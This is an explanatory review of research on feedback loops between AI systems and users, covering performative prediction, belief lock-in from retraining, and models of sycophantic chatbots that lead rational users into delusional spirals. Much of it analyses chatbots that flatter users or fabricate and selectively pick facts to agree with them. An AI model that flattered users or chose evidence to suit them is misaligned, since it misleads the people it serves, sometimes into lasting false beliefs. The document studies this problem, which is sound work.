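*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment with hundreds of real people, whose activity continually changed the rankings they saw. Polarisation rose when the rankings both rewarded engagement and were personalised.

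### From feeds to conversations

Degeneracy only partly fits beliefs. Credence cannot pass 100%, but log-odds have no upper limit, and Jiang and colleagues show that their definitions can handle a bounded quantity rescaled in this way. But unlike interests, beliefs can be right or wrong. A user who hears an endless series of impartial facts should become ever more certain of the truth, so her log-odds are strongly degenerate even though nothing has gone wrong. A damped loop can also amplify a belief without degeneracy.

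Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, a chatbot writes a reply for one reader. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that this difference and the chatbot's ability to infer and remember what a user means could tighten the feedback loop. They present this as a hypothesis, not a measured effect.

Part of the reassuring result from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues should carry over to chatbots, since people with no interest in a conspiracy theory are unlikely to ask for one. But in their simulation, even users who want extreme content get no more of it through recommendations than they would choose for themselves, whereas a chatbot can write as much of it as such a user requests. The remedy of a growing pool does not carry over, because a chatbot's sentences can all be new and still support the same claim. The system would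 have to limit exposure to the claim itself, which the user can bring up whenever she likes.

A user can tell a chatbot what she believes, why she believes it and what she still doubts, whereas a click is only weak evidence of what she wants. The chatbot is therefore closer to Jiang and colleagues' fully informed system, and their warning about accuracy applies if it uses this information to please her. It could instead use the information to find the weakest step in her argument. She can also ask it for the other side, which she cannot do with a click.

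**Retraining and adaptation in context.** A recommender typically updates its estimate of each user as she clicks, and its developers also retrain it on everyone's data. A chatbot adapts to each user through the context of the conversation, and to its users as a whole through retraining, which theorists study as performative prediction. Chaney and colleagues' result concerns retraining, and it may be more relevant to chatbots than the idea of a private bubble because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, developers mostly train a language model on the preferences of all its users together. They add that personalising the model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

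YouTube's recommendations adjust quickly when a user's viewing changes, but a chatbot's replies may not, because the old turns stay in the context. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' second experiment would be easy to adapt to test this. The chatbot would be given 30 or 120 turns in favour of a claim, then the user would turn sceptical, and researchers would count the turns until its replies match those in a conversation that was sceptical throughout.

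**Exploration and counterargument.** A recommender can explore by showing a cookery video to someone who watches politics. In conversation, changing the subject does little to correct a false belief, so the nearest equivalent is an unrequested argument against that belief. A good counterargument acts on the belief itself, so it could work better than exploration does in Jiang and colleagues' model, where showing another item only takes time away from the first. But it has to depend on the evidence, because objecting to every fifth message regardless of its content is no more informative than always agreeing. Li and colleagues also cite a 2018 social media experiment in which exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation, and they advise against making assistants confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive.

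## Retraining a model on users it has influenced

Developers retrain chatbots on newer text and ratings, and some of this data comes from people an earlier version has influenced. The theory of performative prediction deals with this situation. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

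### Stable and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data stays the same whichever model a developer releases. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a *distribution map*, a function D that takes a model's parameters θ and gives D(θ), the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data it gives rise to:

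performative risk(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

They then define two ways for a model to be good:

- A model is performatively *stable* if no other model fits the data from D(θ) better. Retraining on that data gives the same model back.
- A model is performatively *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model faces the data it would itself give rise to.

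Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can check stability using only data from the model she has released, but optimality depends on how people would have responded to all the models she didn't release.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time on its own, and a forecast shifts this chance by 0.3 times the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecast is 64.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast, judged by squared error, is 75%. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, so this forecast is wrong, but its average error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it has made the coin less random.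 A developer who minimised performative risk could therefore gain by making people more predictable, even if the model misjudged them.

### When retraining settles

In *repeated risk minimisation*, the developer fits a model to the current data, releases it, collects the data that results, and fits again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

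Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, meaning that the data resulting from two models differ by at most ε times the distance between their parameters. The curvature of the loss, γ, is high when one model is clearly the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain.

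Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions fails. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will converge, and is more useful for explaining what convergence would mean.

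### A case with one number

Suppose a model's position on some question is a single number, and that users' mean opinion responds to it like this:

mean opinion = 1 + 0.5 × the model's position

Before users encounter the model, their mean opinion is 1. The developer minimises squared error, so each new version takes the latest mean opinion as its position. With squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε is below 1, and here it is 0.5. The first version, at 1, moves the mean opinion to 1.5. The second, at 1.5, moves it to 1.75. Retraining settles at 2, because a model at 2 produces a mean opinion of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

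At that point the model predicts the mean opinion perfectly, and a developer who checks only its accuracy will find nothing wrong. Yet the mean opinion is twice what it would be without the model's influence, so a stable model isn't necessarily harmless. Nor is an optimal one, because position 2 also has the lowest performative risk if people's opinions scatter equally widely around the mean whatever the model does. The definitions of stability and optimality don't take into account what people would have thought without the model. Good calibration doesn't ensure that a model does well even by the developer's own standard, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk.

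Retraining accounts for only half of the shift. If the developer had never retrained the first version, users would have stopped at 1.5. The shift up to that point is one-way influence, so only the rest can count as amplification.

Hardt (2026) works out the general case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If uninfluenced opinion is *s* and the model's influence on it is *f*, retraining settles at s/(1 − f), provided *f* lies between −1 and 1. An influence of 0.9 therefore multiplies opinion by ten. Influence can differ by subject, so the same model could barely change opinion on one question and multiply it tenfold on another.

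When *f* is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on extreme predictions makes it settle, however strong the influence. The result can still be far from where users began. With an influence of 1.2 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model settles at 3.3 and users at 5.

### Users who change slowly

In the original theory, people respond to each model as if it were the first they had met. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on people's current state as well. They write it as a transition map:

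new data = Tr(old data; model)

They define a *stable pair* instead of a stable model. The pair consists of a model and a population, where no other model fits the population better and the model no longer changes the population.

In one of their examples, people move only part of the way towards where the current model would eventually take them in each round. The table applies this to the one-number case, with users who move a fifth of the way in each round.

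| Round of retraining | Mean opinion, users respond fully | Mean opinion, users move a fifth of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Slow users end up in the same place, but a developer who compares two successive versions will see only a small change.

One method of measuring the loop also gives wrong estimates when users respond slowly. Hardt shows that three successive versions of the model are enough to recover both its influence and the users' uninfluenced opinion. In the fast case, the versions are at 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The second step is half the first, so the influence is 0.5, and the uninfluenced opinion is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. With slow users, the versions are at 1, 1.1 and 1.19, and the same arithmetic gives an influence of 0.9 and an uninfluenced opinion of 0.2. Both are wrong,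 although the predicted end point of 2 is still right. Hardt also warns that the method fails if opinion is drifting for outside reasons.

People's attachment to their own past opinions can also stop a loop from settling. Brown and colleagues consider a population whose opinion in each round is 1, plus ε times its previous opinion, plus ε times the model's position. If ε is 0.6, the gap between successive versions of the model grows by a factor of 1.2 each time. Without the attachment, retraining would settle at 2.5. Their general condition for settling is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which for squared error means that ε must be below 0.5 instead of below 1. Self-influence played the same role in the linear model of a conversation. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that depends in any way on the whole history of released models.

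### What counts as deployment inside one conversation

In this theory, deployment usually means releasing a version of the model to everyone. A conversation is then a small part of the data that one version produces, and the model stays the same throughout. On this reading, the theory describes the slow feedback loop through training and explains little about a case like Brooks's, which lasted three weeks.

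The alternative is to count each reply as a deployment. At each turn, the user interacts with the model together with its context, and this combination changes every turn even though the parameters don't. The user's belief carries over from turn to turn, so the version with a transition map applies. A chatbot that adopted whatever opinion the user last expressed would be doing what the developer does in the one-number case, with a "retraining" after every message.

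The convergence guarantees don't apply to real chatbots, because reading more context doesn't minimise an error on the user's messages, and one user's messages are a tiny sample compared with the population that the theorems assume. The idea of a stable pair still does, since a user and a chatbot can reach a point where neither changes the other any further. Stored memory is an intermediate case between reading context and retraining, because it changes how the chatbot responds to one user across conversations but not how it responds to other users.

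### Retraining on what users choose

Developers mostly train chatbots on text and on signals of which replies people like, not to predict opinions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a version of this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users see several candidate outputs from a model and tend to choose the one closest to their tastes. The developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs, while users' tastes drift towards the average of what the new model produces.

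Small advantages compound with repeated retraining. Suppose the model gives answers A and B equally often, draws two candidates each time, and users who see both choose A 55% of the time. After retraining on the chosen answers, the model gives A 52.5% of the time, and after about 30 rounds it gives A 95% of the time, even if users' tastes never change. When tastes do change, they shift toward the winning answer. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough head start in both the model and users' tastes takes over completely, and users end up preferring exactly what the model produces, which they call "winner lock-in". Any possible output can take over this way, and the starting point determines which one does.

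If every round of retraining includes a large enough share of fixed reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. The developer has considerable control over that end state through the choice of reference data.

### The lock-in theorem

Qiu and colleagues study what happens to beliefs about a fact when many users share one language model. They use *lock-in* to mean that a belief becomes dominant in a population and stays dominant. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes a noisy but unbiased measurement in every round. She combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, weighting each by its precision, which is roughly how many measurements it appears to rest on. The AI builds its estimate from the users' combined beliefs.

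Two numbers set how much the AI and its users trust each other. The AI multiplies the precision of each user's belief by λ₁, and each user multiplies the precision of the AI's estimate by λ₂. The users mistakenly treat that estimate as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and they do so again each time the AI learns from their updated beliefs.

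Take 100 users with both trust factors at 0.1, and suppose each user's belief carries the weight of 10 measurements. The AI counts each belief as 1 measurement and adds up 100 of them. Each user then counts the resulting 100 as 10. Exactly as much old evidence comes back as went out, which puts this group at the threshold:

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, recycled evidence dies away and everyone converges on the truth. Above it, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the first rounds dominate permanently. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of converging on the true value is zero in this case. The printed theorem uses the symbol for a user's private average, which always converges on the truth, but the proof concerns the user's combined belief. In numerical runs with the product at 0.9, the groups found the truth. At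 1.0 they still tended towards it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

The false value can still be close to the truth, because any value that is not exactly right counts as false here and the early rounds contain many people's measurements. Solving the paper's equations for 100 users, equal trust factors and a product of 1.1 gives a typical error of about 2% of the noise in a single measurement. The more serious failure is that confidence grows without limit and later evidence stops mattering. The error could be large if people's early measurements shared a bias, but the model assumes they do not.

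Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 users it requires trust factors only a little over 0.1. But each user is likely to get less weight as the number of users grows, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that people scale down their trust as groups grow. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂ whatever the number of users. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's estimate more than its apparent precision justified. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which the researchers name as forces against lock-in.

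### A hundred simulated users

To see whether the same thing happens with beliefs in ordinary language, the team had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The topics were four contested claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, for example that Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the people's beliefs and stated its own. Each person then wrote an updated belief in fewer than ten words, based on a preset level of trust. GPT-4.1 scored every belief from 0 to 1.

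On all four topics, the group's beliefs converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, beliefs started in two opposed camps and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The result held across eight runs.

The instructions explain at least part of this. Agents had to take an "unambiguous stance" and could not call the question complex, which pushes beliefs towards the ends of the scale. The instructions also described the authority to agents as having expertise. The authority had to choose from the beliefs already in circulation, so its own views could hardly widen the range. An alternative set-up avoided the pressure to take a stance, because its agents were simple programs that updated a probability by Bayes' rule, and only the authority was a language model. Agents that began at around 50% on whether Barack Obama was a good president finished at 89%, with very high confidence. This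 makes it more plausible that the loop itself contributes to the effect.

The paper's appendix also reports an earlier simulation that failed. Users asked a chatbot tutor questions and then edited a shared list of statements, which the tutor could read but not change. The list collapsed into a single topic, but this stopped happening when the researchers removed a rule that cut the list off at 100 items. They concluded that the rule had caused the lock-in and dropped the design.

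### The WildChat analysis

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT models through a free website. The release they used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because their opening text matched that of more than 75 others.

The study measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages because it could not measure users' beliefs. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering algorithm arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Two concepts count as far apart if the smallest branch containing both is large. The diversity score runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality,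 politics or religion.

The first hypothesis was that diversity falls over time. For moral and political concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the gap on moral and political concepts. The rise might also reflect users discovering more things to do with a chatbot.

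The second hypothesis was that each new version, trained on newer human data, speeds up the loss of diversity. The researchers tested it with a *regression kink design*, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences on what people write about change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day the website switched versions is evidence that the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity bent downwards at all three switches they could test. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, it did so on every measure. For the January 2024 version, the other measures mostly showed no clear change, and one bent upwards.

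A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were, the date, their language and how they used the site. On all six measures, diversity was lower after more version switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The p-value on the main measure was 0.07. The six measures draw on largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six separate studies.

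Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early-stage evidence. They say that kink designs are vulnerable to other events around the same dates, that they have not ruled out every such confounder, and that they don't know why the drops occurred. They also had to assume that WildChat users resemble the people whose data OpenAI trains on. Even a genuine kink would not establish a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways. If it wrote differently, users' messages could change without their earlier messages having had any effect on the model. Narrower subject matter also doesn't show that users' beliefs have grown stronger.

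*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with data from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that WildChat has far too many expert users and automated requests to represent ordinary chatbot use, and that it identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which is unreliable. In the Copilot data, which tracks individuals reliably, the population's habits changed about three times as much over six months as individuals' habits did, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. If the same was true of WildChat, its diversity could have fallen because different people arrived, even if nobody's thinking narrowed. The analysis of heavy users is meant to rule this out, but it relies on the same scrambled addresses.

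## Why a rational user can be led to a false belief

In the lock-in model, users mistake an AI's estimate for independent evidence even though it partly repeats their own beliefs. The same mistake can mislead one user in a single conversation, even if she reasons perfectly from what she reads. Chandra and colleagues show how with a model simple enough to check by hand.

### How the model works

The user and the bot discuss a question with two possible answers. In each turn, the user states an opinion with a probability equal to her credence in it. The bot then privately draws two facts and reports one, and she updates by Bayes' rule. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer. The bot's reply is sycophantic, and may be false, with probability π, the *sycophancy rate*; otherwise it is impartial.

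The bot has no access to which answer is right and no goal of convincing the user of either one. If she states the opposite opinion next time, a sycophantic reply will support that instead.

Chandra and colleagues compare two kinds of user. A *naive* user assumes that every reply is impartial. An *informed* user knows exactly how both kinds of reply work but doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates π and the answer to the question together. Each kind of user talks to two kinds of sycophantic bot. A fabricating bot can invent facts, while a factual bot can only choose between the two facts it has drawn.

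A *catastrophic delusional spiral* is a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer ever reaches at least 99%. Users began at 50% confidence, and each conversation lasted 100 turns. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

With the fabricating bot, naive users almost never spiralled when π was 0. Spirals were significantly more common at every higher value, including 0.1, and half of the users spiralled when π was 1. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false information, a comparison bot made up random claims at the same rate, whatever the user had said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above 0. Random claims can mislead a user, but as her error grows, the next claim is no more likely to support it.

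The factual bot caused fewer spirals than either of these, but still significantly more than an impartial bot, even when π was 0.1. Informed users spiralled much less often than naive ones. With the fabricating bot, their spiral rate was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, then fell from 0.6 upwards as the sycophancy became easy to spot. With the factual bot, their rate rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 upwards.

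Chandra and colleagues estimate that π, the share of replies chosen to please the user, is 50% to 70% for leading models. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate based on a benchmark called SycEval. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, SycEval tested GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, which are now old models. It also measured how readily the models gave way when a user disputed an answer, which is different from π.

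### The arithmetic of a spiral

Every reply shifts a naive user's log-odds by the same amount, 0.405, towards either the true or the false answer. If she starts at 50%, her credence in the false answer passes 99% once it has been supported by twelve more replies than the true answer.

Let *q* be her credence in the truth. A sycophantic reply from the fabricating bot moves her one step towards the truth with probability *q* and one step away with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it moves her 2*q* − 1 steps. An impartial reply moves her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 steps towards the truth. Her average movement per turn is therefore

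π(2q − 1) + 0.2(1 − π)

If π is 0.5, the average movement is zero when *q* is 40%. The user tends to drift towards the truth when *q* is above 40% and further into error when it is below. A range in which she keeps drifting into error exists only if the average movement is negative for a user who is almost certain of the falsehood. When *q* is 0, the average movement is 0.2 − 1.2π, which is negative if π is above 1/6.

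The factual bot can't always find a fact that suits the user. When she states the true answer, at least one of its two facts supports her with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so a sycophantic reply moves her 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 steps towards the truth on average. When she states the false answer, the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the reply moves her 0.28 steps away from the truth. Weighting these by how often she states each answer gives

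π(0.96q − 0.28) + 0.2(1 − π)

The threshold is now 5/12, or about 42%. At a credence of 50%, the average movement is 0.2 for any value of π, the same as with an impartial bot. So selected truths don't push an undecided user towards error on average, but they keep a user in error if an unlucky run of facts has already given her a false belief.

For convenience, Chandra and colleagues gave the factual bot only two facts to choose from each turn, which makes it look safer than it might be in practice. With five facts, the bot can find support for the false answer 92% of the time, and the threshold falls from 42% to 19%. With ten facts, the threshold is 17%, almost as low as for a bot that makes things up. A real chatbot usually knows far more than two facts about a subject, so a rule against false statements may provide little protection if the chatbot can choose which true ones to mention.

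### Spirals below the threshold

When π is 0.1, both bots are below their thresholds, and users drift towards the truth on average, whatever their current credence. Extra spirals still occurred in the simulations. Even an impartial bot occasionally reports a long run of misleading facts. In an endless conversation, the chance that this ever moves a user twelve steps in the wrong direction is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Most users who move that far do so within the first 100 turns.

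Sycophancy makes such accidents more common because it weakens the correction that follows. A user who is nearly certain of the falsehood moves back towards the truth by 0.2 steps per turn with an impartial bot, but by only 0.08 with a fabricating bot whose π is 0.1. She is then more likely to get another unlucky reply before she has recovered from the last one.

The table shows the chance that a naive user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, calculated from the model's probabilities for a conversation of unlimited length.

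| Sycophancy or fabrication rate | Random claims | Selected truths | Fabricated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 6% | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 15% | 50% |

The 100% figure results from the definition, which counts a spiral even if the user's confidence passes 99% only briefly. If every claim is random, her confidence rises and falls indefinitely and eventually passes 99% for each answer. It does so for the false answer within 100 turns in 23% of conversations.

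Brief crossings matter less when there is a self-sustaining false region. Below the threshold for such a region, every user who spirals would eventually return to the truth if she kept talking. With a fabricating bot and a π of 0.5, a user who has passed 99% confidence in the false belief has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of ever returning to 50%. The paper's measure counts both users as having spiralled, so it does not distinguish a temporary false belief from one that is almost certain to last.

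In the model, when π is 1, the opinion the user first expresses matches her final belief about three times in four. Chandra and colleagues write that the first opinion decides which answer she ends up believing, which is too strong. Her first message moves her to only 60% confidence in whatever she said, and she may well say the opposite next time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The study's model gives the user a fixed question with two possible answers. It also assumes the user knows exactly how strongly each fact supports each answer, which real users have to judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* names this assumption as the study's biggest caveat. The model also cannot represent a claim that changes during the conversation, so it leaves out part of what happened to Allan Brooks, whose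 claims became more ambitious as well as firmer.

**Opinions in proportion to credence.** A user who is 70% sure might always state the answer she favours instead of stating it seven times in ten. Both thresholds would stay the same, because they depend on what she says when she is almost certain. But the false region would grow. For a fabricating bot with a π of 0.5, it would start at 50% instead of 40%.

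What she says when she is nearly certain matters more. To escape the false region with that fabricating bot, she would have to argue the other side in at least 40% of her messages. With a factual bot and the same π, one message in twelve would be enough, because a bot that can't invent facts can support the false answer less easily than the true one.

The model assumes that the user gets no outside evidence. If she also learned one impartial fact each turn from a source other than the bot, she would move a further 0.2 steps towards the truth. The threshold would double for both bots, to 1/3 for the fabricating bot and 5/6 for the factual one. But one outside fact for every chatbot reply is a lot for someone who chats for hours a day. In the nonlinear model of Ghosh and colleagues, requiring the bot to use trusted sources helps if the bot makes things up, but helps less if it cherry-picks,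 because selecting evidence to suit the user adds to the feedback.

Other people can also supply outside evidence. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, extend their model to a network of users who influence one another. When all the users started with the same bias, they stayed deluded, but a small number of well-connected people who learned the truth could correct the others' beliefs. This result follows partly from how the model defines these "teachers", who ignore everyone else's opinion and become more confident at a constant rate without limit. They are therefore bound to persuade the others eventually, and the model leaves open only how long that takes.

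A fixed sycophancy rate may be unrealistic, because a real chatbot could become more agreeable as the conversation goes on. The same paper describes a model by Gallacher in which the bot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction, and reports that this speeds up the spiral.

Chandra and colleagues say that their qualitative results don't depend strongly on the numbers they chose. For example, starting users with more confidence in the truth lowers the spiral rate for every bot but leaves the pattern the same. The thresholds do depend on those numbers, so 1/6 and 5/12 help explain the mechanism but are not safety limits for real chatbots.

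### What a warning changes

The informed user discounts agreement much more than disagreement. Before the first reply, her average estimate of π is 0.5. If she states the false answer and the fabricating bot agrees, the probability of that reply is 0.8 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong, so it adds only ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, to her log-odds. That is a third of what it would add for a naive user. A reply that contradicts her still shifts her log-odds by the full 0.405, because sycophantic replies never contradict her.

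Each further agreement raises the user's confidence by less, because it also makes her more suspicious of the bot. If she starts out 50% confident in a claim and keeps repeating it, and the fabricating bot agrees every time, her confidence can never rise above 60%. To spiral into a false belief, she must sometimes hear evidence for the falsehood after stating the truth. A bot that is sometimes impartial will produce such replies by chance. They are evidence for the wrong answer, and they also make the bot's earlier agreement look more trustworthy. This helps explain why a moderately sycophantic bot misled informed users more often than one that nearly always agreed.

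Agreement from the factual bot loses much less of its value to an informed user. The first agreeing reply is still worth 0.33, four-fifths of what it is worth to a naive user, because even a bot looking for supporting facts finds them more easily when the claim is true. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the factual bot is more effective against informed users because selective truth is harder to detect. Another reason is that its replies contain more real information, and a user who learns from real information can also be misled by an unlucky run of it.

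Probability theory limits how often a user with a correct model of the bot can be led to a false belief. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) describes the limit in terms of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds without going into debt. Her chance of ever reaching $99 is at most 1 in 99. The user's odds on the false answer behave like the gambler's money. They start at 1 to 1, or 50% confidence, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. The user can therefore reach 99% confidence in the false answer in at most 1.01% of conversations, no matter how long they last or how the bot selects its facts.

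For Chandra and colleagues' informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the values of π that she considers equally likely, so the rate can be higher for some values if it is lower for others. The limit can fail if most real bots have a π in the range that misleads her most, because her assumption about what kind of bot she is facing is then wrong. *The Confidence Game* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of users who decide whether to delegate tasks to an AI that may misreport its confidence. In that model, users who know the AI's reporting rule can still do badly if they misjudge how common misreporting AIs are.

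Chandra and colleagues compare their result to *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic model in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is apt, but in both cases the strategy can achieve only so much against someone who understands it. The researchers reply, in effect, that small increases still matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason to take small effects seriously, but the model's percentages don't estimate how many real users are affected.

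### What "even ideal Bayesians" means

The naive user is ideal only in that she applies Bayes' rule without error. Her assumption that the bot is impartial is false, and she is so sure of it that no evidence can change her mind. Even if a claim were true, an impartial bot would support it twenty times in a row only once in about 27,000 conversations. Yet a naive user who gets twenty such replies becomes almost certain of the claim and never suspects the bot.

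Economists have long known that Bayesian learning can fail in this way. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) notes that beliefs are no longer guaranteed to converge on the truth when the learner's model rules out what is actually happening. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) identifies the same problem in a user who wrongly takes a chatbot's examples for a fair sample. An older model places the bias in the reader instead of the source. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) show that people who misread new information as supporting what they already believe can become nearly certain of a falsehood despite an infinite amount of information. Chandra and colleagues show that even a reader without this bias can end up in the same position if the source responds to what she says.

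The result supports the claim that spiralling doesn't require lazy or wishful thinking. But the large effects, such as the 50% spiral rate, occur only with naive users, so the result doesn't show that a rational person who understands chatbots is in much danger.

Chandra and colleagues also argue that their ideal users set an upper bound on how well real people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. This doesn't follow for the naive user, because a real person may trust chatbots less than she does. Someone who ignored the chatbot entirely would never spiral, though she would learn nothing from it. But trusting every reply less protects a user surprisingly little. With a fabricating bot and a π of 0.5, a user who gave every reply half its apparent weight would still spiral in 25% of endless conversations, compared with 31% for a naive user. The distrustful user discounts honest contradictions as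 much as flattery, so the threshold stays at 1/6. The informed user does much better because she discounts mainly the agreement.

Real users who notice sycophancy don't always give the chatbot's agreement less weight as evidence. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy and kept spiralling, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. In the online discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while only about 1.3% said it had damaged their trust. The modelled benefit of a warning depends on users discounting agreement, and someone who enjoys the agreement may not do so even after recognising the sycophancy.

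## Simulating conversations with artificial users

A language model with a persona can write messages to a real chatbot, unlike the formula that represents the user in Chandra and colleagues' model. But the simulated user's belief then exists only in its messages, and it is harder to tell what changes that belief.

### The procedure

1. Write a persona for the simulated user, including what she believes at the start, and choose her opening message.
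2. Give the conversation so far to the chatbot and record its reply.
3. Give the conversation, now including that reply, to the model playing the user and record her next message.
4. Score each turn. Usually a third language model, the judge, rates how strongly a message endorses the belief or how risky the chatbot's reply is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of turns.
6. Run the whole conversation again with different random seeds. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same set-up can produce a calm conversation once and an alarming one the next time.
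7. Repeat with other personas and chatbots, and with controls.

Three controls help separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of a persona written to escalate and of any tendency of the model playing the user to become more dramatic as a conversation gets longer.

| Control | What the experimenter changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed user messages | The user's messages come from an earlier run, so the new replies can't affect them | How far the chatbot escalates without influencing the user |
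| Neutral partner | Bland replies that never take up the claim replace the chatbot's | How far the simulated user escalates on her own |
| One swapped reply | A calmer reply replaces one of the chatbot's, and the conversation continues from there | How far that one reply influenced what followed |

Comparison with a neutral partner, who only asks bland questions, matters most for measuring amplification because it shows how much the belief would have grown without the loop. If a simulated user's expressed belief rises by 3 points with the chatbot and by 2 points with the neutral partner, the chatbot accounts for only 1 point of the increase.

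### Two models escalating together

Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user began by wondering whether her team had meant to exclude her when they went to lunch without her. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot, and a third copy of it rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Some user personas started out more paranoid than others. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that was inquisitive. The researchers ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, ten for each of 30 pairings of user and chatbot personas.

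They then used a regression to predict each message's paranoia rating from that of the other party's previous message, controlling for the speaker's own earlier ratings, the point in the conversation and the pair of personas. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, so more paranoid messages from either party predicted more paranoid replies from the other. If we treat these coefficients as *b* and *c* in the linear model, their product is 0.17. If the two self-influences were equal, the loop gain would be above 1 when each was above about 0.59.

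This is some evidence for a loop between the two models, but the set-up limits what it shows about chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues chose the chatbot's personas to imitate how a chatbot might behave after a long conversation, so they did not test GPT-4o-mini's default behaviour. The same model also played both parts and did the rating, and a general tendency to match the tone of a text could produce both coefficients. The researchers say the simulation can reveal little about human thinking.

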